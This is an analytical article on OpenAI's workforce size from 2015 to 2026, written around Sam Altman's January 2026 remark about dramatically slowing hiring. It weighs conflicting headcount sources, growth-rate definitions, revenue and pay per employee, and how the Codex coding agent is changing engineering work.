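# OpenAI's workforce before and after Sam Altman's January 2026 hiring slowdown

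## OpenAI and how its workforce is measured

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. On 26 January 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a live-streamed town hall that OpenAI planned to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow", because AI lets its employees do more. Gairola (2026) reported the remark the next day in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*. Less than two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026) in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*. Whether this plan conflicts with Altman's statement depends on how "slow down" is measured and how well outsiders can count the company's staff.

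### The company and its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring announced in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and it controls the business, a public benefit corporation named OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the rest. The company is still private. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing earlier in 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*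 (Barmann, 2026) reported that Altman paused that plan in September. The pause also delayed a likely official count of OpenAI's staff, since a company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus, which normally includes the number of employees.

OpenAI mainly sells access to its AI models. People and businesses pay for ChatGPT subscriptions, software developers pay to build the models into their own products, and advertisers are newer customers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Business customers are far fewer but matter a great deal for hiring, because they need salespeople and technical help. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 9 million paying business users in February.

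OpenAI's careers page listed 795 openings, and the team names on it give a fair picture of who works there. Researchers train and study the models. Engineers and product staff turn the models into products, in teams such as Applied AI Engineering and Codex. A large commercial side sells to businesses, and the Technical Success and Forward Deployed Engineering teams help customers get the tools working. Support engineers deal with customers' problems, and some work weekend shifts in Dublin, Singapore and Tokyo. Other staff work in corporate functions such as finance, legal, recruiting and communications, or design hardware and data centres. AI could plausibly save a lot of labour in one of these groups and very little in another, so hiring could slow in engineering, for example, in the same year that it grows rapidly in sales.

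### Headcount, net growth and growth rate

Headcount is the number of people a company employs on a given date, normally excluding contractors. Net growth is the change in headcount over a period, which equals the number of employees who join, including through acquisitions, minus the number who leave. The growth rate is net growth divided by headcount at the start of the period.

Take an invented company that starts with 1,000 people, has 2,000 a year later and 3,200 a year after that.

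| | Headcount at start | Headcount at end | Net growth | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Second year | 2,000 | 3,200 | 1,200 | 60% |

This company's growth rate fell from 100% in the first year to 60% in the second, but it added more people in the second year (1,200) than in the first (1,000). To keep growing at 100%, it would have had to add 2,000. "Slowing growth" can mean either a lower percentage or fewer additional people, so an executive who promises to slow down can meet the first definition while still adding more people than the year before.

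Percentage growth also tends to fall as a company gets bigger, because the same number of newcomers is a smaller share of a larger base. So a falling growth rate is weak evidence that AI, or anything else, changed the hiring plan. A fall in the number of people added would be much better evidence, but that number also depends on how many people leave. If 300 people left the invented company in its second year, it hired 1,500 to grow by 1,200. Had nobody left, hiring 1,200 would have produced the same net growth.

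An increase from 4,500 employees to 8,000 is net growth of 3,500, or about 78%. Either figure must be compared with the previous year's to tell whether there was a slowdown.

The other measure that comes up in arguments about AI and jobs is revenue per employee, which is a period's revenue divided by the average headcount in that period. The invented company averaged 1,500 people in its first year and 2,600 in its second (taking the midpoint of each year's starting and ending headcount). If its revenue went from $600 million to $1.3 billion, revenue per employee rose from $400,000 to $500,000. The staff may have become more productive, but the same rise could also come from higher prices, a hit product, or giving contractors work that employees used to do.

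### Why the public counts disagree

In the summer of 2026, the available figures for OpenAI's headcount included 10,021, 7,000 and roughly 4,500, all published within a few weeks of each other.

A private American company doesn't have to tell the public how many people it employs, so outsiders rely on whatever information becomes available. For a headcount on a particular date, the sources rank roughly as follows, from most to least reliable: legal filings, dated company statements, leaks to established news organisations, standing figures in press profiles, and automated estimates from professional networks.

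Legal filings give the most exact figures but are usually the least complete. British companies, including OpenAI's UK subsidiary, file annual accounts that state their average number of employees. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that the subsidiary had an average of 110 staff that year and total staff costs of £258 million, mostly salaries and share awards. These figures are reliable but cover a tiny part of the company. The average also hides any growth within the year, and the article did not appear until mid-October 2026.

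A direct statement from OpenAI would cover the whole company, and OpenAI knows its headcount from its payroll. But a company chooses when to give a number, how to round it and whom to include, and it has reasons to look large to customers and lean to investors.

News of the 8,000 plan came from a leak, which the Financial Times attributed to two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Tetley noted that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The report deserves to be taken seriously, but while someone inside the company in March could know that it had about 4,500 employees, the figure of 8,000 in December was an intention that managers could revise or fail to meet.

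Press profiles rank lower because their numbers go out of date unnoticed. The Information, a technology news site, maintains an organisation chart of the company titled *OpenAI*. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy gave the headcount as roughly 4,500 in the version of 26 March 2026, and Palazzolo gave the same figure in the version of 16 July. OpenAI's net growth could have been close to zero for those nearly four months, but the company was in the middle of a reported plan to add thousands of people, so it seems far more likely that the reporters updated the names on the chart and not the headcount.

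The remaining sources are data vendors, whose figures are the largest and look the most precise. These firms typically collect public career profiles like those on LinkedIn, match each one to an employer and adjust for people who have no profile. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* lists 8,532 employees for the first quarter of 2026, almost twice the press figure, and 10,021 for June. Some details suggest the data may be unreliable. Revelio Labs classes OpenAI as a financial services company and splits its staff almost equally among finance and operations, sales and marketing, and engineering, with no research group. It also keeps a separate entry for one of the company's legal entities, and *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* lists 464 people there in December 2025.

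Other vendors' figures are no more reliable. The 7,000 figure comes from TrueUp, a technology jobs site, which also lists a valuation of $852 billion and a valuation per employee of $100 million. Those two numbers imply about 8,500 employees. *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2025), by the sales-software firm Unify, lists 2,659 employees in total but 5,012 in New York alone. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026), published nine months later, repeats both numbers.

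Contractors probably explain some of the gap between the vendors and the press. A person who labels data or tests models for OpenAI through an outside firm may well write "OpenAI" on a public profile, and software that reads profiles can't easily distinguish them from an employee. Revelio Labs counts 427 OpenAI employees in South Asia at a median salary of $13,000, which looks more like outsourced work than OpenAI's own payroll. The problem also extends beyond low-paid work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's tools, lists OpenAI as an affiliation for all six authors, although two are business-school professors who took part as paid contractors. A program reading the title page would include those two in the headcount, even though a strict definition excludes them.

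Acquisitions also blur the count. In March 2026 alone, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, and announced that it would buy Astral, which makes tools for programmers. When such a deal closes, the acquired company's employees add to OpenAI's headcount without filling advertised vacancies. One source may count them when the deal is announced, another when it closes, and a third only when they update their profiles. Net growth includes these employees, but a manager talking about "hiring" may leave them out.

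A vendor's headcount figures can be badly wrong and still show the trend, if the errors stay about the same size from quarter to quarter. But OpenAI became much more famous over these years, and the number of people loosely claiming a connection to it may have grown faster than the company did, so the trend also needs support from other sources.

Estimates of OpenAI's revenue per employee depend on which headcount is used. TrueUp gives OpenAI's 2026 revenue as $25 billion, which is about $5.6 million per employee with a headcount of 4,500 and about $2.5 million with 10,021. The choice of headcount alone can therefore greatly strengthen or weaken an argument that OpenAI's staff are extraordinarily productive.

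### Coding agents, Codex and tokens

Altman slowed hiring on the grounds that AI lets fewer people do more. At OpenAI, that AI is mostly Codex. Johnston and colleagues found that by June 2026, Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT as the staff's tool for work.

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task and writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a question and leaves the next step to the user. Suppose the checkout page of an online shop fails on certain phones. A programmer describes the fault in a sentence or two and moves on to other work. The agent searches the shop's code for the relevant files, runs the page to reproduce the fault, reads the error message, changes a few lines and runs the tests. If a test fails, it tries a different change. When the tests pass, it submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes to be reviewed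 before they join the main code. The programmer now mostly specifies the task and checks the result. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents working independently for minutes or hours.

Codex is a coding agent that OpenAI sells to customers and its own staff use. The first version came out in April 2025 and worked only from the command line, the text window where programmers type commands. Later versions were available to more people and on more devices, and a user can now run several agents at once, each on a separate task. People also use Codex for work beyond coding, such as drafting documents and analysing data. At an event for the company's online forum, OpenAI staff demonstrated how agents automate regular performance reports and build interactive prototypes.

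The line between chatbot and agent is blurry in practice, since ChatGPT can also browse the web and run code, and a good deal of Codex use is just conversation. Johnston and colleagues measured how often each product used at least one external tool during a turn, meaning one request and the work that follows it. In a week of June 2026, Codex did so in 60.3% of turns and ChatGPT in 21.9%.

Researchers measure how much people use these systems by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that one token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 300-word email comes to around 400 tokens. Output tokens are the ones the model produces. They can include text the user never sees, because many models write out intermediate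 reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI counts this as output.

Output tokens are a reasonable measure of how heavily a team relies on AI, but a poor measure of how much it gets done. An agent that fixes a checkout page on the first attempt might produce a few thousand tokens, while one that tries two wrong approaches first could produce ten times as many for the same result.

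## OpenAI's headcount from its founding to the end of 2025

OpenAI had 45 employees at the start of 2017 and roughly 4,000 at the end of 2025. It added about four in five of those 4,000 jobs in 2024 and 2025, so those two years are the natural baseline for judging whether hiring later slowed. However, headcount data are sparsest for December 2024, where the two years meet.

### The research laboratory, 2015 to 2022

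OpenAI's *Team update* listed 45 people in January 2017, and OpenAI reported around 100 in March 2019, when it announced its for-profit subsidiary. The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* gives 52 people for 2016, probably from the nonprofit's tax return. Both 45 and 52 can be right, because an American nonprofit's return counts everyone it employed at any time in the year, including people who had left.

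For most of the other early years, almost the only figures come from a list by Mortensen (2024), which cites no sources. It gives 10 employees for 2015, 80 for 2018, 250 for 2020 and 300 for 2021. I would not rely on any single entry. Some match better counts but are listed under the wrong year. For example, the list's 45 for 2017 matches OpenAI's own count from the first weeks of that year, which is effectively a count for the end of 2016.

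*Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post from August 2022, counted about 145 researchers and put them at around half the organisation, which implies a total of about 290 people. For January 2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) described a staff of around 300, while Observer (2024) reported that Altman had put it at 375 that month. Altman's figure is more exact, and he was better placed to know. Either figure implies that OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees around the time it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

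### Counts after ChatGPT

The best headcount for 2023 is 770, reported after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) also gave 770, citing Bloomberg, and an earlier total of 700 from the journalist Kara Swisher, which was too low if all 747 signatories were employees.

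Latka's *OpenAI revenue, valuation & funding* (2026), a data vendor's page, lists 1,100 employees in the following month, December 2023, and credits Forbes. That number is harder to believe, because OpenAI would have had to add 330 people in about a month and then almost nobody until May 2024, when the engineer Calvin French-Owen joined what he remembers as a company of "a little over 1,000 people". French-Owen left in June 2025 and published an account of his time there in July. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had over 3,000 people a year after he joined. His figures are round numbers and not payroll data, but he worked there and had no obvious reason to distort them.

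If OpenAI grew steadily between French-Owen's two counts, it had between 2,000 and 2,250 people at the end of 2024. The calculations below use 2,100. Latka gives 3,500 for September 2024 without recording a source, and Mortensen gives 3,531 for the year. If either figure is right, OpenAI more than tripled within months of French-Owen's arrival and then barely grew until the middle of 2025, which seems very unlikely.

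The best figure for the end of 2025 is roughly 4,000. The Wall Street Journal reported it from financial data that OpenAI had shown to investors, in an article that Low (2026) reposted. It is probably a year-end count rather than an average for the year. The year began with about 2,100 people, so an average of 4,000 would mean nearly 6,000 by December, and the press count for March 2026 was only about 4,500. The Information's organisation chart, by Palazzolo and Muppidi, still had "more than 3,000" on 26 November 2025, which is compatible with 4,000 but was probably out of date.

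LinkedIn counts are much higher than the more reliable figures. Latka cites LinkedIn for 580 employees in 2021, 760 in 2022 and 9,837 in November 2025, and Observer found over 2,000 on the site in mid-2024. Up to 2024 the LinkedIn counts were about double the more reliable ones, so they overstate OpenAI's size but follow its growth fairly well. By late 2025 they were about two and a half times as high, so they also overstate growth in the last year.

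Revelio Labs, by contrast, overstates OpenAI's size and understates its growth rate. Its figure of 2,811 employees for 2023 is more than three times the 770 in the staff letter. The 76.2% growth it reports for the year to June 2026 implies about 5,700 employees in mid-2025, a little under twice French-Owen's figure.

| Date | Best available count | Source and type | Conflicting or weaker counts |
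|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | None | None | 10 (Mortensen, unsourced list) |
| January 2017 | 45 | OpenAI, company statement | 52 during 2016 (The Independent, press); 25 for 2016 (Mortensen) |
| 2018 | None | None | 80 (Mortensen) |
| March 2019 | About 100 | OpenAI, company statement | 150 for 2019 (Mortensen) |
| 2020 | None | None | 250 (Mortensen) |
| 2021 | None | None | 300 (Mortensen); 580 (LinkedIn, via Latka) |
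| August 2022 | About 290 | *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, calculated from a post's count of researchers | 760 for 2022 (LinkedIn, via Latka) |
| January 2023 | 375 | Altman, via Observer | About 300 (Kahn, press) |
| November 2023 | 770 | The Irish Times, press | 700 (Swisher, via Engadget); 1,100 in December (Forbes, via Latka); 2,811 for 2023 (Revelio Labs, vendor) |
| May 2024 | A little over 1,000 | French-Owen, former employee, via Gizmodo | Over 2,000 in mid-2024 (LinkedIn, via Observer); 3,500 in September (Latka, no source); 3,531 for 2024 (Mortensen) |
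| Mid-2025 | Over 3,000 | French-Owen, via Gizmodo | 2,659 (Unify, vendor); about 5,700 (calculated from Revelio Labs) |
| End of 2025 | Roughly 4,000 | Wall Street Journal, via Low | More than 3,000 in November (Palazzolo, press); 9,837 in November (LinkedIn, via Latka) |

### Growth rates and revenue per employee

The next table shows growth calculated from the better counts. The figure of 830 for the end of 2023 is an estimate, interpolated between 770 in November 2023 and about 1,000 in May 2024. The starting figure for 2016 is Mortensen's.

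| Period | Headcount at start | Headcount at end | Net growth | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 | 45 | 35 | 350% |
| January 2017 to March 2019 | 45 | 100 | 55 | About 45% a year |
| March 2019 to January 2023 | 100 | 375 | 275 | About 41% a year |
| 2023 | 375 | 830 | 455 | 121% |
| 2024 | 830 | 2,100 | 1,270 | 153% |
| 2025 | 2,100 | 4,000 | 1,900 | 90% |

Only Mortensen gives year-by-year figures for the period before 2023. In those figures, headcount grew by between 67% and 88% each year from 2017 to 2020, then by 20% in 2021 and 25% in 2022.

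OpenAI's growth rate therefore probably fell in 2025, before Altman said anything about slowing down, while the net number of people it added rose by about half. The rate still falls if the end-of-2024 headcount is put at 2,000 or 2,250. But if the doubtful Forbes figure of 1,100 employees in December 2023 is right, OpenAI grew by 91% in 2024 and 90% in 2025, so the rate barely changed. Under all of these estimates, OpenAI added more people in 2025 than in 2024.

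Revenue grew faster than staff. Documents that Kahn saw projected just under $30 million of revenue for 2022, or less than $100,000 per employee. They put staff costs at $89.31 million, about three times the revenue. The revenue figures for 2023 are too inconsistent to use. The same documents forecast $200 million, while Latka lists $1.3 billion for November and $2.2 billion for December, which look like annualised rates (a short period's revenue scaled up to a full year).

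The revenue figures for 2024 and 2025 are far more reliable than those for earlier years because they come from audited accounts. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, based on documents that the Financial Times also verified. Average headcount was about 1,465 in 2024 and 3,050 in 2025, so revenue per employee rose from about $2.5 million to $4.3 million.

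Most of the rise in revenue per employee from under $100,000 came before OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, so a hit product explains it better than employees getting more done with AI. OpenAI also rents computing power to serve its customers and train its models, and according to Zitron its expenses to Microsoft alone were $17.2 billion in 2025. Its operating loss per employee grew too, from about $6.0 million to $6.9 million.

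### Where the growth came from

In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI divided its hundred people among capabilities (what AI systems can do), safety and policy. It said it was concentrating on new technology rather than commercial products. By August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, about half the staff were not researchers. French-Owen compares the early company to Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's group of scientists accidentally created "the most viral consumer app in history". The company later set out to sell to businesses and governments as well.

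Unlike a research paper, a product with hundreds of millions of users needs people to keep it running, answer complaints, stop abuse and sell it. The clearest numbers are for sales. When Aliisa Rosenthal became head of sales in June 2022, OpenAI had a couple of sales representatives. *OpenAI's former head of sales is entering VC* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she eventually ran a go-to-market group (the people who bring products to customers) of more than 300. Rosenthal took a break in the summer of 2025. If the group was that size when she left, it made up about a tenth of the company, so most of the growth since 2022 must have been in other departments.

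Spending on sales and marketing rose much faster than that, from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) describes the increase as a sign of how hard OpenAI was trying to win users. Little of it can have been pay for sales staff, since even a thousand people at $2 million each would have cost only $2 billion.

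OpenAI opened offices elsewhere, but San Francisco remained by far its largest site. The company announced a London office in 2023 for research, engineering and sales teams. Its British subsidiary employed under 4% of the company's average headcount in 2025. By March 2026, OpenAI's San Francisco offices totalled more than 1 million square feet, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's hardware work and acquisitions brought in specialists but added relatively few people. In the best-known deal, OpenAI bought io, a device start-up co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, in 2025. The deal added about 55 people, roughly 3% of that year's net headcount growth.

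### What fast growth did to the organisation

After one year at OpenAI, French-Owen had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, someone told him there wasn't one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined if the work looked promising. This was quick, but people built the same thing more than once. By his account in Gizmodo, three or four different Codex prototypes were circulating before the company settled on a launch, which a small team then delivered in seven weeks.

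The code suffered as well. French-Owen called the main backend program "a bit of a dumping ground". His account, as quoted by Willison, describes a huge shared store of code, mostly in Python, with no universal style rules. Some of it came from Google veterans who had built systems for enormous scale, and some from new PhDs who had written it for a single experiment. New engineers find code like that hard to learn, and coding agents may too.

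Employees communicated almost entirely through the messaging service Slack, and access to many discussions was restricted. French-Owen received about ten emails in his whole time there, and regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally. The sales team had moved to a different building from product and engineering. Rosenthal told Goldman that she left partly because she missed being close to the people who built things.

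French-Owen also describes late nights and weekend work before the Codex launch. Other staff reported weeks of five 12-hour days or even six 14-hour days, and frequent burnout, according to TechSpot's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*. The long hours suggest that the company had too few people for what it was attempting, but it also seems to have been hiring people faster than it could organise them, judging by the duplicate projects and messy code. An executive could reasonably want to slow hiring because of that disorganisation, even if AI had saved no labour.

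### Departures and pay in 2025

French-Owen's remark about tenure also allows a rough estimate of how many people left. If he was in the top 30% by tenure at a company of a little over 3,000, about 900 people had been there longer than he had. A little over 1,000 worked there when he arrived, so somewhat more than 100 of them, perhaps a tenth or slightly more, had left within the year. All these numbers are rounded and the true rate could easily be a few points higher or lower, but I trust this estimate more than Unify's 5%. Unify also counted only 973 new hires in the year to July 2025, less than half the number French-Owen's figures imply.

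Departures at that rate did little to slow net growth, since OpenAI was adding around 2,000 people a year. But some of the people who left were hard to replace. Palazzolo and Muppidi noted in November 2025 that senior technical and research leaders had left in recent years, and Meta hired several OpenAI researchers in the summer of 2025. The chief executives of Microsoft and Salesforce were already openly pursuing OpenAI's staff during the crisis of November 2023, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023).

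The competition is much clearer in pay. OpenAI's stock-based compensation, meaning pay in shares or rights to shares, averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal analysis that Low reposted, that was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public, and more than seven times what Google disclosed for 2003, after adjusting for inflation. Quartz linked the figure to the fight over AI talent. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* put stock-based compensation at 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at the other 18 companies.

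These figures are consistent. 46.2% of the audited revenue of $13.07 billion is about $6 billion, which divided by $1.5 million gives about 4,000 people. The match doesn't prove the headcount, because the Journal's figures share a single source, but a large error in just one of them seems unlikely.

Pay on this scale gives OpenAI another reason to be careful about hiring. A thousand more employees receiving the average award would add $1.5 billion a year in stock compensation, though most new employees probably receive far less than the average, because senior researchers' awards raise it. The $6 billion in stock compensation was also only about a third of what OpenAI owed or paid Microsoft for the year's services.

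### The British subsidiary's accounts

OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025, according to its accounts. Its total staff costs were more than four times the 2024 figure of £60.7 million, as Ingham reported.

| UK staff costs, 2025 | Total | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | £87.3 million | About £794,000 |
| Share-based compensation | £168 million | About £1.5 million |
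| Pensions and other benefits (the remainder) | About £3 million | About £25,000 |
| All staff costs | £258 million | About £2.3 million |

About 65% of the £2.3 million per London employee is share awards, not salary. Employees usually earn the shares over several years, and the accounts spread the estimated value over that time as a staff cost. Employees get no cash until they can sell the shares, which at a private company normally means waiting for a sale the company arranges. If OpenAI's shares double in value, a new award of the same number of shares costs twice as much, even if salaries stay the same.

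Even the £794,000 average is a poor guide to an ordinary salary, because a few very high earners can raise it a lot in a group of 110. In its first year, for example, OpenAI spent a little over $7 million on pay and benefits, according to The Independent. Its lead scientist, Ilya Sutskever, earned $1.9 million a year in his first few years there, according to tax records cited by Kahn, so he may have accounted for about a quarter of that spending.

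At least part of the subsidiary's £293 million turnover in 2025 came from its parent company, which it charges for research and development work. Turnover per employee, about £2.7 million, is therefore a misleading measure of how much revenue each employee brings in from outside OpenAI.

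## What Altman said about hiring on 26 January 2026

Altman made his remark about slower growth near the end of an hour of questions, in reply to a developer who asked about job interviews. He gave a reason for the slowdown but no figures, and critics soon proposed a different reason.

### The question and the answer

OpenAI held the town hall for people who build products with its models. A post on the company's forum, *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*, billed it as a conversation with builders "from across the AI ecosystem". Founders and students also attended, and some questions came from Twitter.

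The fullest record is a transcript in Wallstreetcn's *"We really messed up"! Ultraman rarely live-streams "reflection"* (2026). It was translated from English into Chinese and back by machine, which turned "Altman" into "Ultraman", so it is a good guide to the order and sense of the exchange but not to the exact words. The English quotations below come from press reports and *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of the recording.

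The questioner, who gave his name as Oleg, said that software development had changed dramatically, but OpenAI still advertised for software developers on LinkedIn. He asked how its interviews had changed. Altman said that OpenAI would keep hiring developers. He then said that, for the first time, it was planning to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because it expected to do "so much more with fewer people" (Tarre, 2026, *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*).

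Altman then warned against hiring too fast before returning to interviews. According to Wallstreetcn, he said interviews had changed less than they should have, and described a task that candidates would complete with AI in minutes. He ended by saying he hoped successful companies would employ people alongside many AI co-workers, but thought firms slow to adopt AI would lose to "a fully AI company" with no staff.

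Altman ruled out a hiring freeze. He expected OpenAI's headcount to rise gradually for a long time, with each person getting much more done. He didn't specify a number of employees, a baseline for comparison, a date by which growth would slow, or a department. Oleg had asked about software developers, so Altman may have had mainly engineers in mind, although his phrase "how quickly we grow" sounds like it refers to the whole company.

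Altman's stated reason for slowing hiring was a forecast that OpenAI would be able to do more with fewer people. This could be true even if AI had saved very little labour by January. Evidence of savings in early 2026 would support his reasoning, but a lack of it wouldn't show that he was insincere.

### What would count as slower growth

Within about a minute, Altman referred to both headcount growth ("how quickly we grow") and the number of people OpenAI takes on ("hire more slowly but keep hiring"). Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace* applied the words "dramatically slow down" to hiring, as other headlines did. The two measures can diverge if the number of people leaving changes.

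The estimates for 2025 let us put numbers on each meaning. OpenAI grew that year from about 2,100 people to about 4,000. If about a tenth of its initial staff left, it hired around 2,100 people for a net gain of about 1,900. The table applies the same departure rate to 2026 and shows how large OpenAI could be at the end of that year and still have slowed down. Altman didn't say what "dramatically" meant, so the last column uses one possible reading, a cut by half.

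| Meaning of "slower" | 2025 figure | Slower if headcount at end of 2026 is below | Half the 2025 figure gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower growth rate | 90% | About 7,600 | About 5,800 |
| Fewer people added | 1,900 | About 5,900 | About 4,950 |
| Fewer people hired | About 2,100 | About 5,700 | About 4,650 |

The gap between the rows is large because OpenAI's workforce nearly doubled in 2025. If the company halved its growth rate in 2026, it would still add about 1,800 people, almost as many as in 2025.

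Altman's claim that the slowdown was a first fits the number of people added each year better than the growth rate. The number added had risen every year since 2023, while the growth rate had probably already fallen in 2025. This only hints at which measure he meant, since the 2025 fall may not have been deliberate.

He may also have meant that OpenAI would hire more slowly than it had planned. If managers had intended to hire, for example, 5,000 people in 2026 and settled on 3,000, Altman could truthfully call that a dramatic slowdown even though OpenAI would be hiring more people than ever. Nobody outside the company could check this without seeing the old plan.

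### The argument against overhiring

Altman said that OpenAI shouldn't "hire super aggressively", then suddenly find that AI can do a lot of the work, and then have "some sort of very uncomfortable conversation", as Tangermann quoted him. He hoped other companies would avoid this too. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI will soon do much of the work for which a company would otherwise hire people.
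2. A company that hires fast now will therefore end up with more people than it needs.
3. It will then have to lay people off.
4. Layoffs are worse than being short of staff in the meantime.

The first premise was most plausible for software, but it covered just some of OpenAI's engineering and much less of its research. Altman predicted at the same event that by the end of 2026, a good idea and $100 to $1,000 of AI usage would produce software that had once taken a team a year. If he was right, an engineer who joined in January could see much of the job change before December. An OpenAI employee at the event said staff could keep Codex running more or less indefinitely on a well-defined task, but open-ended projects were much harder because the results were harder to check. Altman thought AI was still a long way from doing research without people in most fields.

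The second premise doesn't follow from the first. If AI doubles what each engineer can do, a company that wants the same amount of software needs half as many engineers, but one that wants three times as much needs 50% more. OpenAI was trying to do far more in 2026 than in 2025, and Altman himself described people doing "so much more", so a surplus of staff was far from certain.

A company can also deal with a surplus of staff without layoffs. If a tenth of its staff leave each year, a company of 4,000 can shrink by about 400 just by not replacing them. It can also move people to other work. OpenAI had done that only weeks earlier, when Altman ordered temporary team reassignments in a memo to improve ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*. These methods would handle a modest surplus but not a sudden one, since halving the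 staff at a tenth a year would take more than six years.

Altman's case is strongest as an argument about risk. A company can decide to wait before it is sure that AI will take over a job. If an unnecessary hire costs three times as much as leaving a necessary job unfilled, hiring makes sense only when the chance that AI will take over the job is below one in four. If the costs are reversed, hiring makes sense as long as that chance is below three in four.

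Which of these cases describes OpenAI is debatable. Its share awards make a mistaken hire expensive, but it was competing with Google and Anthropic, and a missing engineer could delay a product by months. The argument gives a cautious company a reason to hire somewhat more slowly, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should slow down dramatically.

### More engineers, but slower hiring

The town hall had opened with a question about whether cheaper code would increase the demand for software engineers. The questioner cited the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal because people would find more uses for cheaper power.

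Altman thought it probably would. According to Wallstreetcn, he said that earlier improvements in tools had brought more people into engineering and that he saw no sign of demand for software slowing. He expected many people to use programs written for one person or a small group, and to keep adjusting them. He said the job was "going to super change", with engineers spending much less time typing and debugging code.

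Altman forecast that demand would rise a great deal if people making tools for themselves counted as software engineering, a condition that summaries of the event tended to omit. An accountant who has an agent write a small program to sort invoices would then count towards the increase, even though no company has hired another engineer. Stellar Moments similarly points out that more people doing engineering is different from current engineers keeping their jobs.

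Read this way, the two answers are compatible, because the number of people who make software could rise across the economy while one company hires fewer professionals. But the Jevons answer still weakens the case against overhiring. OpenAI is a software company, so if cheaper code makes more projects worthwhile, it should have more projects too, and might want more engineers to direct the agents.

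Something else would have to limit how many engineers it could usefully employ. Altman mentioned two possible limits that day, good ideas and customers' attention. He told founders that building a product had become much easier but finding people who wanted it had not, although AI was starting to automate some sales and marketing. A company in that position might well hire fewer engineers and more salespeople, so that its total headcount grew almost as fast as before.

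### The financial explanation

Tangermann, writing for the technology site Futurism, linked the slowdown to OpenAI's finances. The company was losing billions of dollars a quarter and planned to spend well over $1 trillion on data centres in the coming years. Growth in paying subscribers was stalling, and unnamed experts had warned that OpenAI could run out of cash within 18 months. In January it had announced advertisements in ChatGPT, which Altman had called a "last resort" in 2024.

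OpenAI's accounts for 2025, which reached the press later in 2026, show an operating loss of about $21 billion, or more than $5 billion a quarter. The 18-month warning was much more speculative than the losses, because it depended on how much new money investors would provide.

Tangermann also cited Altman's "code red" memo of 1 December 2025, but the memo is weak evidence of a cash shortage, because a company desperate for cash would be unlikely to postpone its advertising business. Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported, and moved staff from other projects to do it. The postponed projects included advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI's 'code red' forces slowdown in health AI agents*.

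Competition explains the memo better. In November, Google had released a new version of its Gemini model that beat OpenAI's on industry benchmarks, according to PPC Land. A week after the memo, Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, told a conference that much of the point was to speed up improvement in "focus areas within the models", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's announcement of advertisements the following month is much better evidence that it needed revenue.

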